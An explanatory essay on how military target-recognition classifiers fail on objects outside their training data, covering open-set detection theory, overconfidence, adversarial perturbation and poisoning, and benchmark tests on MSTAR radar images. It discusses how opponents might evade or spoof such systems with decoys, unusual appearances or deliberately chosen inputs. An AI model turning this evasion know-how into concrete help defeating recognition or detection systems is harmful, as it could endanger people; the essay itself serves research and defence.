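# Exploiting what a targeting system was never trained on

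## How recognition systems learn, and what a gap in their training is

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds and labels military objects in sensor data, such as tanks in thermal video, ships in radar images, or people in drone images. Modern versions learn from examples. Engineers gather images, people label what each one contains, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the labels. The examples come from a limited range of objects, views, sensors and conditions, which researchers call the training distribution. An opponent who can guess that range may present something from outside it, called an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, hoping the system will miss a real vehicle or accept a fake one.

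According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2026), most AI in weapons still follows rules that people wrote, though significant efforts are under way to add neural networks. Older recognisers have gaps too. Some compare an image with stored templates, and *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on automatic target recognition (ATR), counts building those templates as a form of training.

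Many gaps exist because training data is expensive and hard to get. The chapter notes that data collection is often the main cost of developing an ATR system, since it requires flight hours, test sites, rented foreign vehicles and drivers. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that conflict hampers the collection of data that matches field conditions, which leaves autonomous systems open to failures "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022) used a public set of visible and thermal images, taken at ranges from 1,000 to 5,000 metres, that holds eight classes of vehicle, a small part of the variety on a battlefield. Armed forces rarely publish the list of classes for a system in service, so an opponent has to infer it.

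### One image through the system

*Definitions and Performance Measures* describes the basic design of an automatic target recognition (ATR) system. Given a thermal image of a vehicle at the edge of a wood, a prescreener searches the whole image for patches that stand out from their surroundings and passes a list of candidates to a classifier. The list has to be limited because the classifier has limited computing capacity. The classifier discards clutter, such as a hot patch of ground, and labels whatever remains "tank" or "truck". The system then reports a location, a label and a probability estimate. A threshold on the score determines which reports go forward, and a person usually reviews them. According to the chapter, most ATR systems are really aids to a human operator.

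If the prescreener misses the vehicle, the classifier never receives it, so there is no doubtful score for anyone to check. Otherwise, the result depends on the classifier's confidence score.

A neural classifier computes a raw score, z, for each label. A function called softmax then turns these scores into confidences that add up to one. The confidence for label i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all labels j. Suppose the labels are tank, truck and armoured carrier. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give "tank" a confidence of 0.94. Another object that matches all three labels badly might get raw scores of 1, −2 and −3. The differences between the scores are the same, so "tank" again gets 0.94.

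The confidence score therefore ranks the available labels against each other but does not measure whether any of them fits. A closed-set classifier, which must give every input one of its known labels, will label a vehicle that appeared nowhere in its training, and may do so with high confidence. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, measured how often this happens with photographs of aircraft. They trained on 50 types and withheld 50 others. Among the withheld aircraft that drew a confidence of 0.9 or more, an ordinary confidence threshold accepted 87 per cent as known types. The share was only 48 per cent with an older, weaker image encoder, even though that encoder was less accurate on the known types (10 per cent, against 50 for the better one). A system that refers only its low-confidence cases to a person would not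 send these mistakes for review.

Engineers can add a label for "other", and *Definitions and Performance Measures* allows one at any level of detail, such as any main battle tank not on the list. But a classifier that learns "other" from examples learns the kinds of objects that somebody collected, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls modeling every possible unknown intractable. Training on a large part of the internet doesn't solve the problem either. Vision-language models match an image against a list of written class names, and *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) found that they frequently misclassify objects missing from that list and that simply lengthening it made things worse.

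The more ambitious remedy is open-set recognition, which labels the known classes and rejects whatever belongs to none of them. It relies on a novelty detector, which scores how unfamiliar an input is and rejects it past a threshold. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish detectors that use the classifier's own internal features from detectors that run as a second algorithm around it. The built-in kind needs less computation, but its performance depends on that of the classifier it is supposed to check.

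### Two kinds of gap

A known object's signature, meaning how it appears to a given sensor, can change while its correct label stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the rule linking inputs to labels, p(y|x), does not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and has to work at night. A tank under snow is a similar case.

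The other possibility is that the system encounters an object of a class that its training never included, which researchers call semantic shift. Hodge and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a car built for Europe encountering a Chinese traffic sign. The military equivalent is a vehicle that entered service after the engineers finished collecting training data.

Novelty detectors are designed to treat these two situations differently. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several such detectors, states the usual aim that they should flag new classes but treat known classes with an altered appearance as familiar, since the classifier should be able to handle them. By that standard, a novelty detector should not flag a disguised tank, so if the classifier fails to recognize the tank, a detector working as designed raises no alarm.

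The boundary between a new class and an unfamiliar form of a known class also depends on how the labels are defined. The SA-19, an air-defence system, comes in tracked and wheeled versions. If a model has learned only from tracked ones, a wheeled one is an unfamiliar form of a known class when the label is "SA-19", but a new class when the labels separate tracked from wheeled systems. Published tests have to stipulate which definition applies, and their results depend on that choice.

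Even a complete inventory of the training images would not show someone trying to exploit a gap exactly where the model errs. Hodge and colleagues point out that a model can fail on things that were in its data, because it didn't learn them during training. It can also succeed on things that were not in its data, which is the purpose of learning from examples instead of memorising them.

### Hiding and faking

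In evasion, the system misses a real target or labels it as something harmless, while in spoofing it classifies a non-target as a target.

A spoof usually works by resembling the training data. A decoy tank succeeds when its signature is similar to those of the tanks in the training data, so a novelty detector, which flags unfamiliar inputs, offers little protection. Evasion can instead work by departing from the training data. A truck that doesn't resemble any truck in the examples may score too low to be labeled "truck", which is one possible explanation for the zebra-striped trucks in the war in Ukraine.

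A closed-set classifier always outputs one of its known labels, so an object that doesn't closely resemble any target can still be labeled as one. An opponent would struggle to plan on this without testing the model, because the label depends on details that can't be learned from a list of training data. An unusual appearance is also unlikely to hide an object from a prescreener, which picks out whatever contrasts with the background. An outlandish paint scheme might defeat the classifier but make the vehicle the most conspicuous thing in the frame.

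Even with the same software and error rates, a novelty detector can be a weakness or a safeguard depending on what happens to inputs the system rejects as unknown. If the system ignores them, the detector helps the evader, because an odd-looking tank drops out of the report. If the system refers them to a person, as Hodge and colleagues suggest it may, the evader gains some delay and someone on the defender's side has to review the input.

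### Perturbations and poisoning

Much of the research on fooling image classifiers concerns adversarial perturbations rather than gaps in training. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that an attacker computes from a model to make the model err. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the classic form. An attacker with full access to the model searches for the smallest change δ to an image x that makes the model assign x + δ a label of the attacker's choosing. Without that access, an attacker can query the model and study its answers, or prepare the attack on a substitute model and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target model.

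The altered picture may look like an ordinary tank to a person. It exploits the arithmetic of a particular model, whereas exploiting a training gap takes only a good guess about the training data. The term "evasion" can mislead here, because NIST uses it for doctored inputs at deployment generally, whether they hide a target or fake one.

The limited evidence suggests that attackers outside laboratories often don't use optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages. Of 4,600 samples that the system had marked uncertain, the researchers identified 100 as adversarial, and the attackers had made these by cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation. However, the sample excludes any attack good enough to make the detector confidently wrong. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study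 from the research institute RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined attacks meant to hide objects from US Department of Defense systems. They judged many of them infeasible in operations because the attacker would need to know too much and the routes of attack were impractical.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker inserts or alters examples in the training data so that the finished model contains a flaw the attacker put there. The attacker needs access to the data or its suppliers to do this, but not to exploit a training gap, which exists before the attacker does anything.

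### Thresholds and scores

Engineers usually grade a system that must both find and label objects by mean average precision (mAP). *Evaluation Metrics*, part of the documentation for HEART, a software library for testing models under attack, names mAP as the main measure for object detection. For each class, testers lower the reporting threshold step by step and record precision, the share of reports that are right, and recall, the share of real objects found. Average precision summarises the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over all classes, from 0 to 100 per cent. Missing a real tank and reporting one that isn't there can both lower mAP, so HEART also has separate measures for disappearance and hallucination. Objects outside the class list may not count at all. *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes a "don't care" category for objects whose detection leaves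 the score unchanged, and a test that puts unfamiliar vehicles in that category will reveal nothing about gaps in training.

Novelty detectors need their own threshold. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass a sensor, 900 of familiar kinds and 100 unfamiliar. The engineers have set the detector to accept 95 per cent of the familiar vehicles, so it wrongly rejects 45. If it also accepts 40 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, 40 get through with a familiar label attached. Reviewers then receive 105 rejected vehicles, 45 of them familiar. If only 10 of the 1,000 vehicles were unfamiliar, reviewers using the same detector would receive about 50 familiar vehicles and 6 unfamiliar ones, and may well stop looking hard.

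The 40 per cent figure is the false positive rate at 95 per cent, a standard statistic that papers define in two incompatible ways. *In or Out?* (2023) and *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) use the definition above. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) sets the threshold to catch 95 per cent of the anomalies and reports how many normal inputs are wrongly flagged. The two definitions can give very different figures for the same detector.

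One popular method of setting the threshold, which *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) describes, takes the lowest confidence that the classifier gives to examples of known classes and rejects anything below it. This method uses no examples of unknown classes. In tests on remote-sensing images, *Few-Shot Open-Set Hyperspectral Pixel-Wise Classification with Spatial Aware Label Propagation* (2026) found that a threshold of 0.4 accepted almost all the unknown pixels and one of 0.8 began to reject known ones. The best threshold varied with the number of labelled examples. For ATR, *Definitions and Performance Measures* warns that no threshold guarantees a given level of performance on new data.

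To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a detector scores a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object that this pays too little attention to the threshold. For example, one detector might score 80 of 100 unfamiliar vehicles as stranger than every familiar one, and the other 20 as less strange than any. Another might score each of the 100 as stranger than exactly 80 per cent of the familiar ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.80, but when set to keep 95 per cent of the familiar vehicles, the first lets 20 unfamiliar vehicles through and the second lets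 through all 100.

Real results show a milder version of this. Safaei and colleagues trained on five of their eight vehicle classes and withheld the other three. In visible light, with all ranges pooled, plain softmax confidence reached an AUROC of about 0.95, but the same method correctly sorted only 81 per cent of vehicles into the five known classes and "unknown".

Theorists have proved limits on what any such detector can learn, but a more practical problem in war is that AUROC measures performance on unfamiliar inputs drawn at random, whereas an opponent chooses which ones to send. The 40 vehicles that got through in the example above might all be of one type, and an opponent who found out which type could send more of it.

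## What theory says about detecting the unfamiliar

Engineers who build a novelty detector have plenty of familiar examples but few or none of what an opponent will send. Most theoretical results on learning from such one-sided evidence are discouraging, but each depends on conditions that may or may not hold for pictures of tanks.

### Open space

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the first formal account of the problem. It treats each image as a point in a space with one dimension per measured feature, and a classifier divides this space among its labels. In its simplest form, a support vector machine, a common classifier at the time, divides the space with a flat boundary. Everything on one side gets the label "dog", no matter how far it lies from any dog in the training data. In the paper's illustration, a raccoon gets that label because the classifier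 has learned only to separate dogs from frogs and birds, and nothing limits the dog region on its other side.

Open space is the part of this space that lies far from any known example. Scheirer and colleagues define the open space risk of a classifier f as

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx ÷ ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier recognises the class and 0 elsewhere, O is the open space, and S is a large ball containing O and all the training examples of that class. The ratio is the share of the region the classifier assigns to the class that has no data nearby to justify the label.

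Suppose a system measures a single feature. Trucks score between 0 and 2, tanks score between 4 and 6, and the system labels everything above 3 a tank. Scores within 1 unit of the tanks' range count as near the data, and S runs from −100 to 100. The system labels 97 units of S "tank", and 93 of those are open space, so the risk is 0.96. If S extends to 1,000, the risk rises to 0.996. A second boundary at 7 would reduce it to zero.

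Scheirer and colleagues add a second boundary of this kind and adjust both to minimise R_O(f) + λR_E(f), where R_E is the error on the training data and λ sets its weight. The training error is needed because a system that accepts only near-copies of its training images has little open space risk but rejects most new pictures of tanks. With more than one feature, the region between two flat boundaries still extends infinitely along them, and the paper presents the method only as "a step toward a solution".

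The paper also defines how open a problem is, as 1 − √(2 × training classes ÷ (testing classes + target classes)). The vehicle test by Safaei and colleagues, with five classes to recognise and eight in the test, is 12 per cent open. If a hundred kinds of vehicle could appear, openness for the same system would be 69 per cent.

Open space risk measures volume, which may not matter to an opponent. Scheirer and colleagues justify their formula by a principle of indifference, which treats every label as equally likely where there is no data. A good decoy lies close to real tanks in feature space, in a region the formula treats as safe. The definition therefore precisely identifies the fault of labelling unlimited regions without evidence, but has little bearing on lookalikes. Scheirer and colleagues note that other definitions are possible.

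### Confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common kind of neural network reports high confidence on inputs far from its training data. A threshold that rejects low-confidence predictions would therefore miss these mistakes.

ReLU networks contain units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region the raw scores follow a linear formula, Vx + a, with one row of V for each label. Because the number of regions is finite, scaling an input x by a growing factor α eventually moves it into a region that extends to infinity, where it stays. From then on, each label's score changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two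 labels tie for the highest rate, the gap between the top score and the rest grows without limit, and softmax turns that gap into a confidence approaching 1.

The theorem covers almost every starting input x, provided that no region's V contains two identical rows. Identical rows would mean that two labels' scores always change together. Hein and colleagues call this condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it.

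A one-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose the scores of two labels differ by 2x, so that the confidence in the leading label is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), which is 0.88 at x = 1 and 0.99995 at x = 5. If the training examples all lay between −1 and 1, the classifier would be more confident about an input at x = 5 than about any of them. A rule that rejects everything with confidence below 0.9 would reject the entire training set and accept everything beyond about 1.1. Raising the threshold to 0.999 only moves that cutoff to about 3.5. Temperature scaling, a popular correction that divides all the scores by a constant before the softmax, stretches the curve, but confidence still approaches 1 as x grows.

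Some classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, become less confident far from their training data. In these networks, each training example contributes to the scores by an amount that shrinks with distance. Far from the data, every score approaches zero and confidence approaches an even split, such as a third for each of three labels. Hein and colleagues called obtaining a similar guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem.

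The theorem does not directly apply to camera images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because it requires inputs that can grow without bound and pixel values lie in a fixed range, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. Networks can still be highly confident about strange images within that range.

Later work further limited where the theorem applies. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out that layer normalisation, a step in many large vision models that rescales a network's internal values, keeps the scores bounded and so prevents the effect. They also designed an extra label for "none of these", whose score grows with the square of the network's internal features and so exceeds every other label's score on inputs far enough from the training data.

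The proof covers only distant inputs. In a one-dimensional example, the two known labels score x and −x, and the extra label scores 0.1x² − 1. At x = 20 the extra label wins by 39 to 20, but at x = 5 the classifier still gives a known label a confidence of 0.97. To deal with nearer inputs, Rashid and colleagues train the extra label on a collection of unfamiliar images.

In targeting, the unfamiliar inputs that matter are probably those nearer the training data. Chen and colleagues' classifier accepted unfamiliar aircraft with high confidence in ordinary photographs, whereas Hein and colleagues' theorem concerns images scaled towards infinity. The theorem is a good reason not to treat confidence as a measure of distance from the data, but it doesn't predict how often a camera-based classifier will misidentify a new vehicle.

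### What a detector can learn from familiar examples

Novelty detectors don't have to use softmax confidence, so a better method might exist. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, investigated whether any method could work in general. In their setup, an algorithm receives n familiar examples and produces a rule that labels familiar inputs and rejects the rest. They call detection learnable if, as n grows, the rule's expected error approaches the lowest that any rule available to the algorithm could achieve. This must hold for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

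If any pair is allowed, detection is not learnable for any repertoire that contains more than one way of separating familiar from unfamiliar, because the two can overlap. Suppose a fifth of tank images and a fifth of decoy images are indistinguishable. A rule can accept every tank or reject every decoy, but not both. The best way to treat the ambiguous images depends on how common decoys are, which can't be learned from a training set that contains only tanks.

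Fang and colleagues proved that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs can fail even when they never overlap with familiar ones. The theorem applies when the set of rules available to the detector meets three conditions: for any input, the set includes a rule that rejects it; the rules can accept infinitely many inputs; and the set has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension measures flexibility as the largest number of points that the rules can sort into two groups in every possible way. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension normally means that learning will succeed, but it does not under these conditions.

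Grading detectors by AUROC instead of error doesn't help. A parallel theorem applies to detectors flexible enough to rank any given input as the strangest, once the number of possible inputs reaches (28d + 14) log(14d + 7), where d is the VC dimension of the detector's possible rankings. Even if d is a trillion, that threshold is roughly 10^15, far below the more than 10^240 possible greyscale images of ten by ten pixels with 256 levels of brightness.

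If familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite, an algorithm can learn to detect novelty, provided it can choose from almost every conceivable rule. Digital images are finite in number, but with so little structure to rely on, the algorithm would in effect have to memorise the familiar ones, and would need to see nearly every one that could occur.

If engineers have a finite number of familiar datasets, detection is learnable exactly when a single rule can come close to the best possible performance both on the familiar data and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. According to Fang and colleagues, their theory supports detection when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style, but a decoy builder tries to make those differences small. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect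 one detection algorithm to work universally.

These proofs sit awkwardly beside the good scores that detectors often get on benchmarks. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, tried to reconcile the two by relaxing what counts as learning. Under uniform learnability, some fixed number of examples is enough to reach a given accuracy, whatever the distributions turn out to be. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm still has to reach that accuracy eventually, but the number of examples may depend on the distributions, with no ceiling that anyone could state in advance. The answer varies with what one assumes:

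| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known size separates them | Yes | Only if the familiar region also has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and one of the two distributions is smooth | Yes | Only if the familiar region also has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex (no dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
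| The same, and the familiar examples do not pile up on the region's edge | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

The result in the first row disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Any finite set of familiar examples is consistent with infinitely many pairs of distributions, and a rule strict enough for all of them rejects too many familiar inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri showed that if a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, every algorithm has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) on some pair of distributions. When 10 per cent of inputs are unfamiliar, this minimum is 9 per cent, only slightly below the 10 per cent error from accepting everything.

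Detection is easier when every unfamiliar input lies further than some distance τ from every familiar one. The algorithm can then accept only inputs within τ of a training example. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it covers more of the familiar region as examples accumulate.

In war, an opponent picks the unfamiliar distribution. With the ball method, the number of examples the defender needs depends on the familiar distribution, so the opponent's choice doesn't affect it. Where learning is only non-uniform, engineers can't know beforehand how many images of familiar vehicles will be enough. If they stop collecting images too early, the detector rejects many of the vehicles it was built to recognise.

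An opponent can attack the assumptions. A decoy builder works to close the gap, and once a decoy comes within τ of a real tank, the guarantee no longer holds. The smoothness assumption is also vulnerable when it applies to the unfamiliar distribution. It limits how much of that distribution can concentrate near any one point, but an opponent who finds an object that works will send it repeatedly. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may be succeeding because benchmarks have convenient properties and contain "average-case" samples.

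### The case against detectors built on classifiers

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to how most novelty detectors work. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, published an earlier version as a position paper. Most detectors reuse a classifier trained only on known classes. Some measure how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training examples, and others measure the classifier's uncertainty about the label. Neither quantity is the probability that the input came from a different distribution. Training also encourages the classifier to learn only the features that separate the known classes.

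To demonstrate this, Li and colleagues trained a small network to sort photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 per cent accuracy. They then gave it dogs. Telling cats from trucks doesn't require knowing how cats differ from dogs, and cats and dogs overlapped almost entirely in the network's features. The researchers tried to detect the dogs using Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the centre of the nearest class, relative to the spread of the training examples. This gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A recogniser trained only to tell tanks from trucks might likewise lack the features to tell a tank from a self-propelled gun.

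A three-class network is easy to fault, so Li and colleagues also tested networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They gave a linear classifier, which they called an oracle, the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. Even the oracle could not fully separate the two kinds of image on the harder datasets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses those features, which is a little too strong because a more flexible oracle might find a separation that a linear one misses.

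Much of the rest of the error came from irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to select the most informative dimensions, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the dimensions that helped with one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others. Engineers who tune a detector on the unfamiliar examples they have collected may therefore make it worse at detecting other kinds.

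Detectors based on indecision can mistake ambiguous familiar images for unfamiliar ones and miss unfamiliar images that look clear-cut. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so the classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. The detectors reached an AUROC of only about 0.6 when separating those photographs from unfamiliar ones. With thresholds set to keep 95 per cent of familiar images, they accepted over 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones on average across 14 networks.

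Li and colleagues agree that larger models and wider training data help. But even with the largest model they tested, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data, the oracle still had more than 5 per cent error on a hard test, and real detectors did considerably worse. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that models with such broad training beat those trained only on ImageNet by a large margin, though it also described current benchmarks as significantly limited. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 56 models and found that sophisticated training methods that raise accuracy on known classes can harm novelty detection.

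The most recent test, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), is the least encouraging. It tried 21 detectors on each of eight networks with a new set of unfamiliar images. With thresholds set to keep 95 per cent of familiar images, every combination of detector and network accepted most of the unfamiliar ones. Scale has improved the features, but it hasn't removed the problem that Li and colleagues describe.

Another popular remedy is outlier exposure, in which engineers show the network unfamiliar images during training and penalise it for being confident about them. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection on most of their tests with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which looked very different from the training outliers. It also reduced accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10 per cent. In a military system, such images would include tanks under snow or seen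 through haze, so a defender who trains against strange objects may recognise ordinary ones less reliably in bad conditions.

An explicit "unseen" class did no better when the test images differed from the examples of that class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Bayesian methods estimate uncertainty about a model's parameters. That uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulates, so in Li and colleagues' experiment the Bayesian detector got worse with more training examples.

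Another approach drops the classifier, models the familiar data directly, and rejects inputs to which the model assigns a low probability. Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to argue that this probability is also the wrong quantity. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data rates inputs as stranger the further they lie from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. An absurd model that puts the familiar data infinitely far to the left rates larger numbers as stranger, and it detects unfamiliar inputs better, with an AUROC of 0.92.

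On this view, a detector should estimate the ratio of an input's probability under the unfamiliar distribution to its probability under the familiar one. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) had already defended such likelihood ratios as the principled method. The numerator is the difficult part because it requires a model of the unfamiliar distribution, and in war the opponent decides what that distribution is.

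Li and colleagues have drawn few published replies. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, responds to them directly and mostly agrees. Balachandran had measured an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and traced it to a faulty test in which the supposedly unfamiliar class, memos, had been in the training data. With memos removed and the models retrained, the score rose to 0.911. Some alarming results may therefore come from badly built tests. But when Balachandran checked 24 standard pairs of datasets for the same fault, the check flagged only one, which was difficult rather than contaminated.

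After correcting the fault, Balachandran still found a gap like the one between Li and colleagues' oracle and their real detectors. Across 19 settings, a method with access to labelled unfamiliar examples separated them from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without that access closed the gap. Often the model does contain the information that would expose a novelty, but the detector has no way to locate it. A defender who captures an example of the new object would therefore be much better placed than one who has to anticipate it.

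The argument doesn't show that current detectors are useless. A detector can measure the wrong quantity and still do well if that quantity happens to track novelty for the objects in the test, as softmax confidence did on Safaei and colleagues' vehicles in visible light. But there is no guarantee that it will track novelty for the next object.

### When an opponent picks the input

An AUROC averages the separate scores of different unfamiliar objects, so it can hide large differences between them. If 95 of 100 unfamiliar types of vehicle score 0.98 and the other five score 0.30, the overall AUROC is about 0.95. If an opponent sends only those five, the same detector has an AUROC of 0.30, which is worse than guessing.

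The same shift from random to chosen inputs can reverse a comparison between detectors. In Li and colleagues' example with the bell curves, the absurd model won because the unfamiliar inputs happened to lie on the right. If the opponent moves them to the left, centred on −2, the absurd model's AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.08, while the accurate model's stays at 0.86. The example was meant to count against modelling the familiar data, but it supports doing so when an opponent can choose the side, because a detector tuned to one expected kind of novelty relies on the opponent presenting that kind.

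Hein and colleagues saw the difference between average and worst case in their experiments. They first trained networks to report low confidence on random noise images, but the networks still gave highly confident answers for images in the immediate neighbourhood of the noise. They then searched near each noise image for the version that drew the most confidence, and trained the network on that version instead. This reduced overconfidence on noise and on unrelated photographs, with similar accuracy on the original task. The result is evidence that defenders can train for the worst case, at least within a neighbourhood they have specified. Researchers have also attacked novelty detectors in the laboratory with inputs computed to look familiar.

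An opponent still has to find the weak inputs. The gap between the detector's average and worst-case performance measures how much an opponent with perfect knowledge of the detector could gain. An opponent who can only guess at the training data gains an unknown fraction of that, and if the guesses are no better than chance, the average is the right forecast.

The theorems don't directly cover physical objects. They treat an input as a point that can lie anywhere in the input space. In the field, an opponent chooses an object, and the range, angle, weather and sensor turn it into many different images. A vehicle that falls in a blind spot in one frame may be outside it in the next. It also has to drive, carry its load and withstand rain, which rules out most of the inputs that a worst-case proof allows. In these respects, the theory probably overstates what an opponent can do.

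In other ways the theory makes the defender's task look easier than it is. The positive theorems assume that the training examples come from the same distribution as the familiar objects the system will meet, but images of rented vehicles at a test site are distributed differently from images of muddy, damaged vehicles at the front. A familiar tank can therefore fall outside the balls that Garov and Chaudhuri's method draws, even if the opponent has not disguised it.

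The distances in these proofs also have no physical units. None of the papers relates τ to a coat of paint or a change in engine heat, and an engineer couldn't measure it on a vehicle. The proofs leave out the prescreener and the human reviewer, though either may catch an error the detector misses or introduce a new one. An impossibility theorem rules out only a guarantee that covers every case, so a detector without one might miss a particular decoy nearly every time or almost never.

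## Tests on targets left out of training

Researchers often test how a recogniser handles unfamiliar vehicles by removing every image of certain vehicles from the training data, then testing the system on both the known and the withheld vehicles. It should label the known ones correctly and reject the withheld ones. Nobody chose or altered the withheld vehicles to deceive the system, so the results give a baseline for accidental novelty, such as a vehicle the engineers had no pictures of. An opponent who can try many objects and keep the ones that work should fool the system more often than this baseline, but these experiments don't measure how much more often.

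### MSTAR and SAMPLE

Most public tests of this kind use radar images from Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR), a US programme of the 1990s. The sensor was a synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from echoes collected as it moves. According to *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025), Sandia National Laboratories provided the images, which were taken from a Twin Otter aircraft at downward angles of 15, 17, 30 and 45 degrees. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) credits the dataset to the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and calls it a key academic benchmark for the past three decades.

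The ten types are two tanks (T-62 and T-72), the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, the BTR-60 and BTR-70 armoured carriers, the BRDM-2 scout car, the 2S1 self-propelled howitzer, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. Each image is a small crop centred on the vehicle, so these crops test only the classifier, not the prescreener.

Under standard operating conditions, researchers train on images taken at 17 degrees and test on images taken at 15. Extended operating conditions introduce a larger change. For this change, *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) uses a different viewing angle (such as 30 or 45 degrees), another version of the vehicle, or added noise.

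Common networks reach 99 per cent accuracy on the known types under standard conditions, according to Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition*. But the test is easy, because in their version the training and test images of each type show the same vehicle. The network learns one particular T-72 and then has to recognise the same T-72 from an angle two degrees shallower. *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification* (2017) tested five versions of a network on other vehicles of a known type. They were 6 to 9 percentage points less accurate on vehicles missing from the training data, and the best version dropped from 96 to 90 per cent.

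The Air Force Research Laboratory later released SAMPLE, which pairs 1,345 measured MSTAR images with simulated ones of the same vehicles in the same configurations. The pairs let researchers test whether a network trained on simulated images can recognise measured ones. Three small networks in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) scored 100 per cent on the measured images, but recognising them after training only on simulated ones is harder. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks this way and got 11 to 26 per cent accuracy on measured images, where guessing would give 10. Adding heavy random noise to the training images raised this to between 73 and 92 per cent.

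### Which vehicles are missing

In an early test outside radar, Army Research Laboratory work by Safaei and colleagues used visible and thermal images of eight vehicle types. They added a yes-or-no classifier for each known type. The main classifier picks the nearest known label, and the yes-or-no classifier for that label then accepts or rejects the vehicle. They withheld three randomly chosen types from training and repeated this with three different choices. In thermal images, the AUROC was 0.96 at 1,000 metres and 0.88 at 3,000 metres, where the target covers fewer pixels.

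In thermal images with all ranges pooled, the new method's AUROC was barely higher than that of plain softmax confidence (0.93 against 0.92). However, it correctly sorted 86 per cent of vehicles into the five known types and "unknown", against 78 per cent for softmax. Much of that gain seems to have come from a better-placed threshold.

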